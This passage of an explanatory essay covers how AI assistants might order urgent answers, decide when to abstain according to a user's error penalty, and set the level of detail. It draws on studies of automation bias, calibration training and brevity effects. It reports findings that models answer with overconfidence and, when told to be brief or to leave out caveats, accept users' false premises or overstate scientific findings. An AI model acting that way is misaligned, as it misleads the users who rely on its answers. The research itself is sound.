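An assistant controls the middle part through the order of its sentences. At 150 words a minute, the rate in the negotiation study, a 300-word spoken answer would last two minutes. The parent would hear the advice to call the poison centre after four seconds if it took up the first ten words, but only after nearly two minutes if it came at the end. Moving that sentence to the start would save more time than skipping the model's thinking would in any row of the stopping-time table.

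An urgent answer should therefore begin with the action and then give the reasons. For the parent, it might start: "Call the poison centre now, even if your child seems well. Keep a piece of the mushroom if you can." It can then explain that symptoms are slow to appear, since a parent who read that first might think there was time to wait. As with an anytime algorithm, the reader can stop at any point and already have the most useful part. Because the answer still includes the reasons, it also avoids some of the errors that short answers cause.

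Doctors who treat emergencies seem to want this order. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, surveyed 19 physicians, nearly all in emergency medicine, about a system to help them treat injured children. Seventeen wanted it to show the recommended treatment, and 15 wanted the patient information behind it. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. In later interviews, some doctors found a risk level hard to interpret by itself, because they couldn't tell from "medium risk" whether to act.

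A language model writes word by word, so a conclusion in its first sentence can't benefit from reasons it writes later. If the model starts with the action without reasoning beforehand, it is guessing and then defending the guess. An assistant can avoid this by reasoning before it writes anything the user sees, which takes time, or by opening with an action that is right whatever the reasoning would have found.

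### Why hurried users check least

A quick recommendation may be wrong, and the user is the last person who could catch the mistake. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied whether people still catch such mistakes when they are short of time. In their main experiment, 316 members of the public spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to each alien's symptoms. Most of them had a simulated AI adviser, which recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Roughly half of the participants also saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien.

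When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people accepted 41% of the flawed recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. Those with a timer spent 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 for those without. Their average score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 out of 1 compared with 0.77, because the adviser was usually right. Among people who had no adviser, time pressure lowered the score much more, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advice was more valuable when time was short.

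The participants were amateurs solving puzzles, and experts might be more careful. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology professionals estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate beside them, half of them under a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, they gave its advice a weight of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

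Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. The countdown seemed to make these mistakes worse, as the experts' estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average with it and 19 without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI still reduced the experts' average error, both with and without the countdown.

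Swaroop and colleagues found a possible way to protect people who rely too much on advice. When these people faced a hard puzzle under time pressure, their accuracy was 70% if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and 55% if they saw the advice first. Across all participants who saw a mixture of both formats, answering first took about 23 seconds longer. If the extra time was similar for people who rely too much on advice, answering first is worthwhile when a second of delay matters less than about 0.65 percentage points of accuracy, but not in a real emergency.

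Holding advice back makes people think for themselves, but the advice can also arrive after they have decided. Mastrianni and colleagues tested their system by giving 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers 12 simulated cases, each with a spoken report and a countdown. A display summarised the patient's condition during the report. In half of the cases, it also recommended for or against a blood transfusion and brain surgery after the report ended. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high in those cases as without any AI support. But for about a third of the decisions, the provider had already answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

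These results are a problem for the stopping rule, which gives urgent answers less thought. Less thought means more mistakes, and hurried users catch fewer of them. Suppose cutting the thinking time doubles the chance of a wrong recommendation from 5% to 10%, and users follow wrong recommendations at the rates Swaroop and colleagues measured. Without time pressure, a user would follow a wrong recommendation 0.05 × 0.41, or about 2%, of the time. With time pressure, the figure would be 0.10 × 0.59, or about 6%, which is nearly three times as high even though the system makes only twice as many mistakes.

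The formula should therefore measure the quality of what the user ends up doing. A system that plans its time by the accuracy of its own answers will stop too soon. A warning that the answer may be wrong won't help much if the user stops reading after the first line. It is safer to spend the few seconds available choosing an action that does little harm if the system has misjudged the situation.

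People also sometimes hurry more than they need to. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI adviser that was wrong half the time. People took about 30 seconds when there was no time limit but only about 20 when a bonus depended on answering within 30, and this made them slightly less accurate. Among those who also saw a written explanation of the advice, the time limit made people worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. ChatGPT wrote the explanations and could produce one for either verdict, so a fluent explanation didn't indicate that the advice was right.

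People can even keep hurrying after the reason to hurry is gone. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the timer came and went every five minutes, and people who had worked against it once kept working quickly after it disappeared. So a user's rushed manner is weak evidence of a real deadline. An assistant that knows the situation can tell the parent that there is no time to spare, or tell the cook that there is no rush even if the pan is hot.

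## Tolerated error and the decision to answer

When an assistant stops thinking, it has an answer and some chance that the answer is right. It can give the answer or decline to answer (abstention), for example by saying "I don't know". The better choice depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one loses λ (lambda, the error penalty) and abstention is worth 0. If q is the chance that the answer is right, the expected value of answering is

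q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = q(1 + λ) − λ

This is better than abstaining when it is above zero, which happens when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the confidence target p, the chance of being right that the user requires before the system should answer. Rearranging it gives λ = p/(1 − p). A user with a 90% target therefore treats a mistake as nine times as bad as a right answer is good. The cook's 99.9% comes from the same rule, with λ = 1000.

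The table shows what an answer is worth to different users if it has an 80% chance of being right:

| Confidence target (p) | Error penalty (λ) | Expected value of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.0 |

The assistant should give this answer to the first two users and withhold it from the others. The rule predates language models. C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition in 1970.

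The rule needs a good estimate of q. If the system puts q at 95% when it is really 80%, it will answer a user whose target is 0.9 and lose a point per question on average. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it reports 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. But calibration isn't enough. A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% for every question is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and it would never answer a user whose target is 0.75.

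### Stating the target in the prompt

Most tests of language models in effect set p to zero. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep making up facts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong.

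Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above p and warning that a mistake loses p/(1 − p) points. Some school exams already publish a penalty of this kind. They suggest values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for p and print the penalties as 1, 2 and 9. The 2 is a misprint, because the formula gives 3 when p is 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a p of two thirds, so a model that was 70% sure should answer if it followed the printed penalty but abstain if it followed the 0.75 threshold.

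If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, no model can score best at every penalty unless it is always right. A model that answers readily does well when the penalty is small, but a more cautious model scores better as the penalty grows. If the prompt states how confident the model must be to answer, one model could score best at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different confidence thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

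The revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in May. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the revised paper uses a different scale, on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention p. The expected score for answering is then q, the probability that the answer is right, so the model should still answer when q is above p.

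Some public benchmarks penalise mistakes but use one fixed penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks 6,000 factual questions and scores models from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring amounts to λ = 1, or a target of 50%. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

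Fable's error rate works out to about 22% of the questions if the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would lose about 1.3 points per question on average, and answering no questions would score better. A model that knew about the higher penalty should answer fewer questions.

### How models respond to a stated target

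Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a method called RiskEval. They gave models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash questions ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The prompt stated a penalty between 0.1 and 100, which corresponds to a target between 9% and 99%. The penalty had little effect on whether the models answered, and even at 100 they answered almost every question.

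Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, then themselves applied the threshold rule to those figures. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models reported. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5 nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

But every model scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% on average, and its figures differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points. So the models both overestimated q and failed to compare it with the target. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

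*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and three other models were more responsive. The prompt gave the target as a percentage and told the model to estimate its chance of getting a multiple-choice question right, without writing the number down. If the estimate fell below the target, the model was to abstain by choosing an extra option. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not at the right point. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a target of about 46%, although the instructions called for answering at any target up to 80%.

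Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3, to resemble its activity when it was more or less confident. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. This is good evidence that a model's internal confidence affects whether it answers. The models Wang and colleagues tested may therefore have had some of the information they needed. Part of the difference between the studies' results may be because those models had to work out the target from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the comparison in the prompt. The studies also used different questions and models.

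Moon separated the effects of the wording and the target. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher target should raise abstention.

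The models' jump from 20% to 91% was a response to the suggestion that they could abstain, not to the user's target. The results might be less stark for the largest models. Moon reports that four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' revised paper did abstain more at higher targets, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored less than they would have by not answering at all.

### Why training on varying targets failed at first

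A developer could try to train the rule into the model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked a random target for each maths question, stated it in the prompt, and scored the attempts with the matching penalty, a method they called Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT).

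The trained model still abstained about as often at every target, and often refused to answer even at p = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues thought that training on so many targets at once made the learning signal too noisy.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause in how the training compares attempts. ERT used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores a group of attempts at the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

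Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, abstaining twice and giving a wrong answer twice:

| Step | p = 0.5 (λ = 1) | p = 0.9 (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0, 0, −9, −9 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 4.5, 4.5, −4.5, −4.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The penalty is nine times as large in the second column, but the last step removes the difference. The same happens in any group with exactly two different scores. If all the attempts get the same score, the results are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

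The penalty's size still has some effect only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. With one of each, the abstention's normalized reward is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 0.59 when p is 0.9, so training encourages abstaining more at the stricter target. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

The proposed fix, RLEC, leaves out the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as the target p approaches 1. It is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99, so a few questions with strict targets can outweigh the rest. RLEC therefore multiplies every score by (1 − p)^b. Multiplying all the scores for a question by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the model should still answer when q is above p.

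With b = 0, the scores are the original ones. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p, so no penalty is larger than 1. Neither setting worked well throughout training. At b = 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. At b = 1, it barely distinguished them at all.

The likely reason is that, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap between a wrong answer and an abstention grows from 1 to 9 with b = 0, but only from 0.5 to 0.9 with b = 1. When b = 1, the gap between a right answer and a wrong one is always 1, whatever the target. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model gets a strong signal early and stable training later.

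Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, may have had the same problem. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with scores equivalent to b = 1 and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only about 2 percentage points. The reduction was just as large in a comparison model whose training penalty never varied. But each model trained on only 504 questions, so the lack of data could also be the cause.

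### How well RLEC meets the target

He and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, RLEC's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The ERT model's behaviour hardly changed. RLEC had learned to respond to the target, but its 81% accuracy at p = 0.9 was still well short of 90%. A model that followed the rule perfectly would exceed 90%, because each of its answers would have at least a 90% chance of being right.

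On school arithmetic, RLEC met every target on average, but on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points over targets from 0 to 90%. A model trained without any targets fell short by 39. RLEC did abstain more often, which halved its losses, but the answers it still gave were almost as unreliable. A 30-billion-parameter version did little better on these questions.

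Control was much finer on competition mathematics. He and colleagues raised the accuracy target in one-percentage-point steps to 95%, and accuracy generally met or exceeded it, even though the targets used in training went no higher than 90%. They suggest that mistakes on SimpleQA more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for the model to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. A user might see the system meet its target on algebra and wrongly trust the same setting for an obscure date.

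Even meeting the target on average might not satisfy a user. Suppose a model answers 80 questions with a 99% chance of being right and 20 with a 60% chance. Its accuracy will be about 91%, so it meets a 90% target. But 20 users who asked for 90% got answers with only a 60% chance of being right. The threshold rule applies to each question, but He and colleagues, like most testers, can measure accuracy only over many questions.

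Stricter targets also require more training examples. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies how many a learner needs. For a system that always answers, the shortfall from a perfect score at target p is its error rate divided by 1 − p. An error rate of 1% gives a shortfall of 0.1 at a target of 0.9 but 1.0 at 0.99, where the system scores no better than one that never answers. In the simplest theoretical setting, such a system needs about ten times as many examples to keep the same shortfall when the target rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

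Moon found another weakness by training a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer, using targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient target of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. At 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A user who wanted short answers would have lost nearly all the caution from training. Moon didn't use RLEC's method, but the result shows why developers should test tolerated error together with the user's other preferences.

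### Making the comparison outside the model

The alternative is to get a confidence figure for each answer and have an ordinary program compare it with the user's target, p. Raising the target can then never give the user an answer that the program would have withheld at a lower target. The assistant can also compute the answer and its confidence figure once, then apply each user's target to them. How well this works depends on the quality of the confidence figure.

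Wu and colleagues turned to this approach after ERT failed. They imagined applying every possible target to the model's stated confidence, c, and averaged the resulting rewards. If all targets are equally likely, the reward is

2c − c² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one

If a model reports confidence c and its true chance of being right is q, its average score is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. For example, if q is 0.8, reporting 0.8 scores 0.64 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.60 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.55. A 4-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics was better than GPT-5 at filtering out its own mistakes on hard competition problems, but worse than leading models at recalling facts.

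He and colleagues compared RLEC with a similar method, RLCR, which also rewards accurate confidence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC stayed closer to the target, but RLCR scored higher once they counted the useful answers each method withheld. For the larger model, RLEC did better on both measures. The two methods had about equal error rates when they answered the same share of questions. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so it couldn't distinguish a user who wanted 91% from one who wanted 99%.

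In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trace this kind of problem to scoring each answer separately. That pushes confidence towards 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, so too many answers end up with the same confidence value. Their method, CARE, pools answers to different questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the cutoff that accepts the most answers without exceeding a given error rate. It then rewards the model for putting right answers above the cutoff and wrong ones below, with a bonus for using varied confidence values.

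On mathematics, CARE could answer 42.4% of questions with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. On other subjects, after training on Wikipedia questions, the share rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. These figures use the best cutoff for the test questions, which can only be found by knowing the correct answers. A real assistant has to choose its cutoff in advance, using other questions.

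Using probabilities fitted to one set of questions to decide whether to answer another can go badly wrong. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct, converted their replies into probabilities using one set of trivia questions, and applied the same conversion to another set. At a target of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the new questions and did worse than if it had answered none. When the conversion was fitted to the same kind of questions the system was tested on, it answered 17% and did slightly better than answering none.

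Terven and colleagues had more success by training a second copy of the model to judge the first one's answers. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement, this selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Each training run took under 40 minutes, compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning. But on another set of questions, the selector too scored lower than answering nothing would have.

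Making the comparison outside the model seems better for an assistant with many users, because the decision to answer then doesn't depend on whether a prompt mentions abstention or asks for brevity. Neither this approach nor RLEC has solved the harder problem of estimating q on unfamiliar questions.

### Between a full answer and silence

When a system abstains, it withholds any partial information it has. It can instead give the answer with a probability, such as "probably edible, about 95%", and let users apply their own error penalty. This works only if the probability is accurate and the user knows how to use it. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating a probability can also sound absurd, as in saying that one is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

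A system can also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Suppose a system is 30% sure of the day on which a bridge opened, 60% sure of the month and 95% sure of the year. For a user with a target of 0.9, it should give just the year.

Tests that accept only one answer would mark a correct but less detailed answer wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed GRANOLA QA, which accepts answers at several levels of detail and measures both how accurate and how informative they are. They also had models generate several answers and combine them into one that kept only what they had in common. If the answers give different days in 1961, for example, the model answers "1961". Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average when less detailed answers counted as correct.

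A vaguer answer is easier to get right, so a system that aimed only for accuracy would say almost nothing. How specific the answer must be again depends on what the user has to decide. "It's an Amanita" names only the genus, which is too vague for the botany student. But the genus includes death caps as well as some edible species, so the answer is enough for the cook to decide not to eat the mushroom.

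Longer answers need a different approach, because they contain many claims that could each be wrong. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes the least certain claims until the rest meet a chosen error rate.

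Mohri and Hashimoto's method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those that score below a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using practice answers in which people have marked the mistakes. With 99 practice answers and a tolerated error of 10%, it chooses the lowest cutoff that leaves at least 90 of them free of mistakes. If new questions are of the same kind as the practice ones, a filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no mistakes. The method could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text.

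The guarantee covers all questions together, including those where nothing remains of the answer. Terven and colleagues similarly point out that, for conformal methods that withhold whole answers, the chance of releasing a wrong answer is different from the error rate among the answers released. If the system removes everything from 50 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 50 contain a mistake, the error rate is 10% overall but 20% for the users who received an answer. The guarantee also does not cover whether the missing claims were important.

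Removing a claim can also make the rest of the answer impossible to follow, for example if the claim is a step in a proof. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model to keep the whole solution and highlight the uncertain steps. A student can check those steps, but a hurried reader may ignore the highlighting.

### What a single target leaves out

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" treats all mistakes as equally bad. For the cook, some mistakes are clearly worse than others. If the assistant were 99% sure that the mushroom is poisonous, the cook's target of 99.9% would require it to say "I don't know", although the cook badly needs the warning.

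Setting a separate penalty for each kind of mistake removes this absurdity. If the penalty is 1000 for wrongly saying "edible" and 1 for wrongly saying "poisonous", the assistant should say "edible" only when it is more than 99.9% sure, but it can say "poisonous" when it is more than 50% sure. A warning such as "it could be deadly, so don't eat it" requires even less certainty, because it is true and useful even when the chance of poison is only 5%.

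The rule also assumes that silence costs nothing. A driver approaching a fork in the road has to turn one way or the other, and will have to guess if the assistant doesn't answer. If abstention loses s points, the assistant should answer when

q > (λ − s)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the confidence target falls from 0.9 to 0.5 if abstaining loses 4 points. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, the assistant should always give its best guess. The usefulness of an abstention also depends on what the assistant says with it. "I don't know, but the poison centre will" helps the parent far more than "I don't know", although a benchmark would usually score the two alike.

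An answer can be factually correct and still wrong for the user because the assistant misunderstood the query. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. When a system estimates its chance of being right, it should include the chance that it understood the question. A system that is 95% sure of its facts but only 80% sure of what the user meant has about a 76% chance of giving a right answer, if the two are independent. If its target is 90%, it should ask what the user meant.

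Finally, the person who sets the target may not be the person who suffers from a mistake. Suppose a market trader wants to know whether a basket of wild mushrooms is safe to sell. The trader gains 1 point from a sale and loses 1 point in refunds from a mistake, so the trader's own target would be 50%. If a poisoned customer loses 1000 points, including that loss raises the penalty to 1001 points and the target to about 99.9%.

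Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that reflect real harm, but thought them impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An assistant still has to consider that harm when it answers the trader. The cook may reasonably choose to take some risks with their own dinner, but the trader has no right to make that choice for customers. The assistant should therefore let users raise the target as high as they like, but not lower it where a mistake would seriously harm someone else.

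## Preferred detail and the risk of leaving things out

Once an assistant has decided to answer, it still has to choose how much to say. Users tend to ask for this in a single word, such as "brief" or "detailed", but the word covers at least five things: the length of the answer, how technical its vocabulary is, how many claims it makes, how precise they are, and how much justification it gives for them. Each can change while the others stay almost the same:

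| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | Symptoms of death cap poisoning take several hours to appear. |
| Length | When a person has death cap poisoning, it takes a period of several hours before the symptoms of it begin to appear. |
| Technical vocabulary | *Amanita phalloides* intoxication has a symptomatic latency of several hours. |
| Number of claims | Death cap poisoning appears several hours later and can kill. |
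| Precision | Symptoms of death cap poisoning take 6–24 hours to appear. |
| Justification | Hospital records show death cap symptoms appear after several hours. |

Every sentence in the table has ten words, except the deliberately long one. In ordinary writing these components tend to increase or decrease together, so a system can easily change the wrong one. A parent who asks for plain words wants "death cap" instead of *Amanita phalloides*, but still needs the number of hours. The botany student might want the Latin name and the evidence in as few words as possible.

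### Whether models hit the requested level

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could explain the same thing to people with different levels of education. The benchmark contains 13,392 questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" A high school student might be satisfied to learn that air molecules scatter sunlight, while a physics graduate might want to know how the scattering depends on wavelength. The researchers had GPT-4 write separate explanations for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Raters then guessed which of the three groups each explanation was for.

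For GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions, the raters' majority guess matched the intended education level about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for blind guessing. The raters thought most of the explanations were meant for high school students. When the researchers used explanations they had found on the web for 40 questions, the match rose to 79%. But the graduate-level ones came from journals and research papers, and the elementary ones from a forum where people ask for very simple explanations, so the sources may have made the levels easy to recognise. In a second experiment, people with each kind of education found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their needs than the ones from the web. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

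Newer models control the length of an answer much better than its vocabulary or number of facts. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models write five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Each step up in expertise was supposed to add more unfamiliar words, more facts and more text. DeepSeek-V3.1 increased the length at all four steps for 97 of the 98 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best on vocabulary, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions, and the number of facts for 33%.

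Claude failed on vocabulary at some step for 54% of all questions, and at the last step, from a postdoctoral researcher to a senior one, for 45% of all questions. Few people would expect those two readers to need very different words, but the overall findings held when the levels ran from a child to an expert.

Some answers grew longer while using simpler words and fewer facts, because explaining an idea can take more words than naming it. A system that used length to measure detail would count such an answer as more advanced. Length can also be unreliable when the target is very short. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that extremely brief summaries of scientific papers varied enormously in length.

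Readers are not always good judges of detail. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, showed 32 people explanations of a work plan for robots and a human worker on a construction site. Of the 19 who read a version that the model had written in high detail, 12 took it for a summary, but 26 of the 32 recognised the tone as casual or formal. The researchers concluded that people struggle to tell whether an explanation is short or long when they have nothing to compare it with. Also, only experts received the detailed versions, and they may be used to reading longer explanations. With a plan for farm work, 13 of the 19 recognised the detailed version.

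The participants then chose the level of detail they preferred and received a new explanation. In the construction case, the score for level of detail rose for 14 people and fell for 12, though the researchers worded the question differently the second time. A user who asks for more detail may therefore be no happier after getting it.

A system can sometimes avoid choosing a level. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people consult a laptop adviser that followed a fixed script. The basic version recommended only an amount of memory, such as 8–16 GB. Other versions added a category ("entry-level to mid-range"), a sentence about what memory does, or both.

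People who knew little about laptops rated how much they had learned at 2.86 out of 5 with the basic version and 3.97 with both additions. Adding the category alone made no difference. People who knew a lot gave ratings that didn't differ significantly between versions, and if anything they found the amount of information more appropriate with both additions. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend giving the explanations to everyone. This is reasonable when an explanation takes one sentence, but an expert might not want to read a page of basics. The study measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it would have led them to a better laptop.

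### How a short answer misleads

The common ink cap is an edible mushroom that makes people ill if they drink alcohol with it. If the cook asks whether common ink caps are edible, "yes" is short and true, but it leaves out a warning that anyone drinking with the meal needs.

Summaries can also make a narrow finding sound broader than it is. Suppose a study reports that 60% of the 80 older adults who took a drug slept better. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim like this. It can drop the number ("older adults who took the drug slept better"), move from the past to the present tense ("the drug helps older adults sleep"), or turn the result into advice ("older adults who sleep badly should take the drug").

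One study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Summaries by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek made broad claims more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries of abstracts by three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. On medical abstracts, the gap for GPT-4o was 45 points with a simple prompt and 60 points when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies.

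Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because human experts summarised the same medical articles without making significantly more broad claims than the originals. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Some of the broadening may be harmless, since Peters and Chin-Yee counted every instance without asking whether the evidence justified it. Their tests ended in March 2025, so they don't cover models released since.

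A short answer may also leave a user's false assumption uncorrected. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions, some of which were based on satirical news stories and other misinformation. Some prompts also told the model to answer briefly. These instructions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. The researchers suggested that brief answers leave too little room for the nuance or justification a model needs to reject a false claim. The wider problem persists in newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) found that models that reason before answering were no better than others at resisting leading questions and subtle false premises.

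But lack of room is probably not the main reason. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 requests that rested on false premises. One request was for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. Across six models, adding a word limit raised the share of responses that treated the falsehood as fact by an average of 8.9 percentage points. A simple request to be brief raised it by only 2.2 points.

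In a test of four models with prompts that also discouraged extra comments, the size of the limit hardly affected the average share, which was 27% with a limit of 50 words and 28% with a limit of 3,000, compared with 17% with no limit. Three thousand words leave plenty of room for a correction, so the models may be treating any limit as a sign that they should just do the task. GPT-5.1 fits the original explanation better, since its share fell from 18% at 50 words to 12% at 3,000, about the same as with no limit.

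Instructions to leave out caveats led models to accept false premises far more often than instructions about length did. With a 50-word limit, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 17% of the false premises. When the prompt also told it to state the claim as fact and leave out caveats and disclaimers, it accepted 97%. Models varied widely in how easily a prompt could stop them from correcting an error. When Chen, Lin and colleagues combined a task, a format, a limit and a hint to add nothing extra, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4% of the premises and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 60%.

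Even when a user says "keep it short", an assistant should still correct any error, since a correction can be as brief as "It launched in 2012, not 2008."

### When a shorter answer is more accurate

Shortening an answer can also remove mistakes. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) told models to give brief answers (fewer than 50 words for mathematics) to 115 benchmark problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, from 40%. Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

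But Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them with ordinary prompts, so almost any change of prompt might have raised their scores. Brief answers also didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on questions about a passage of text, which may require a model to connect several sentences.

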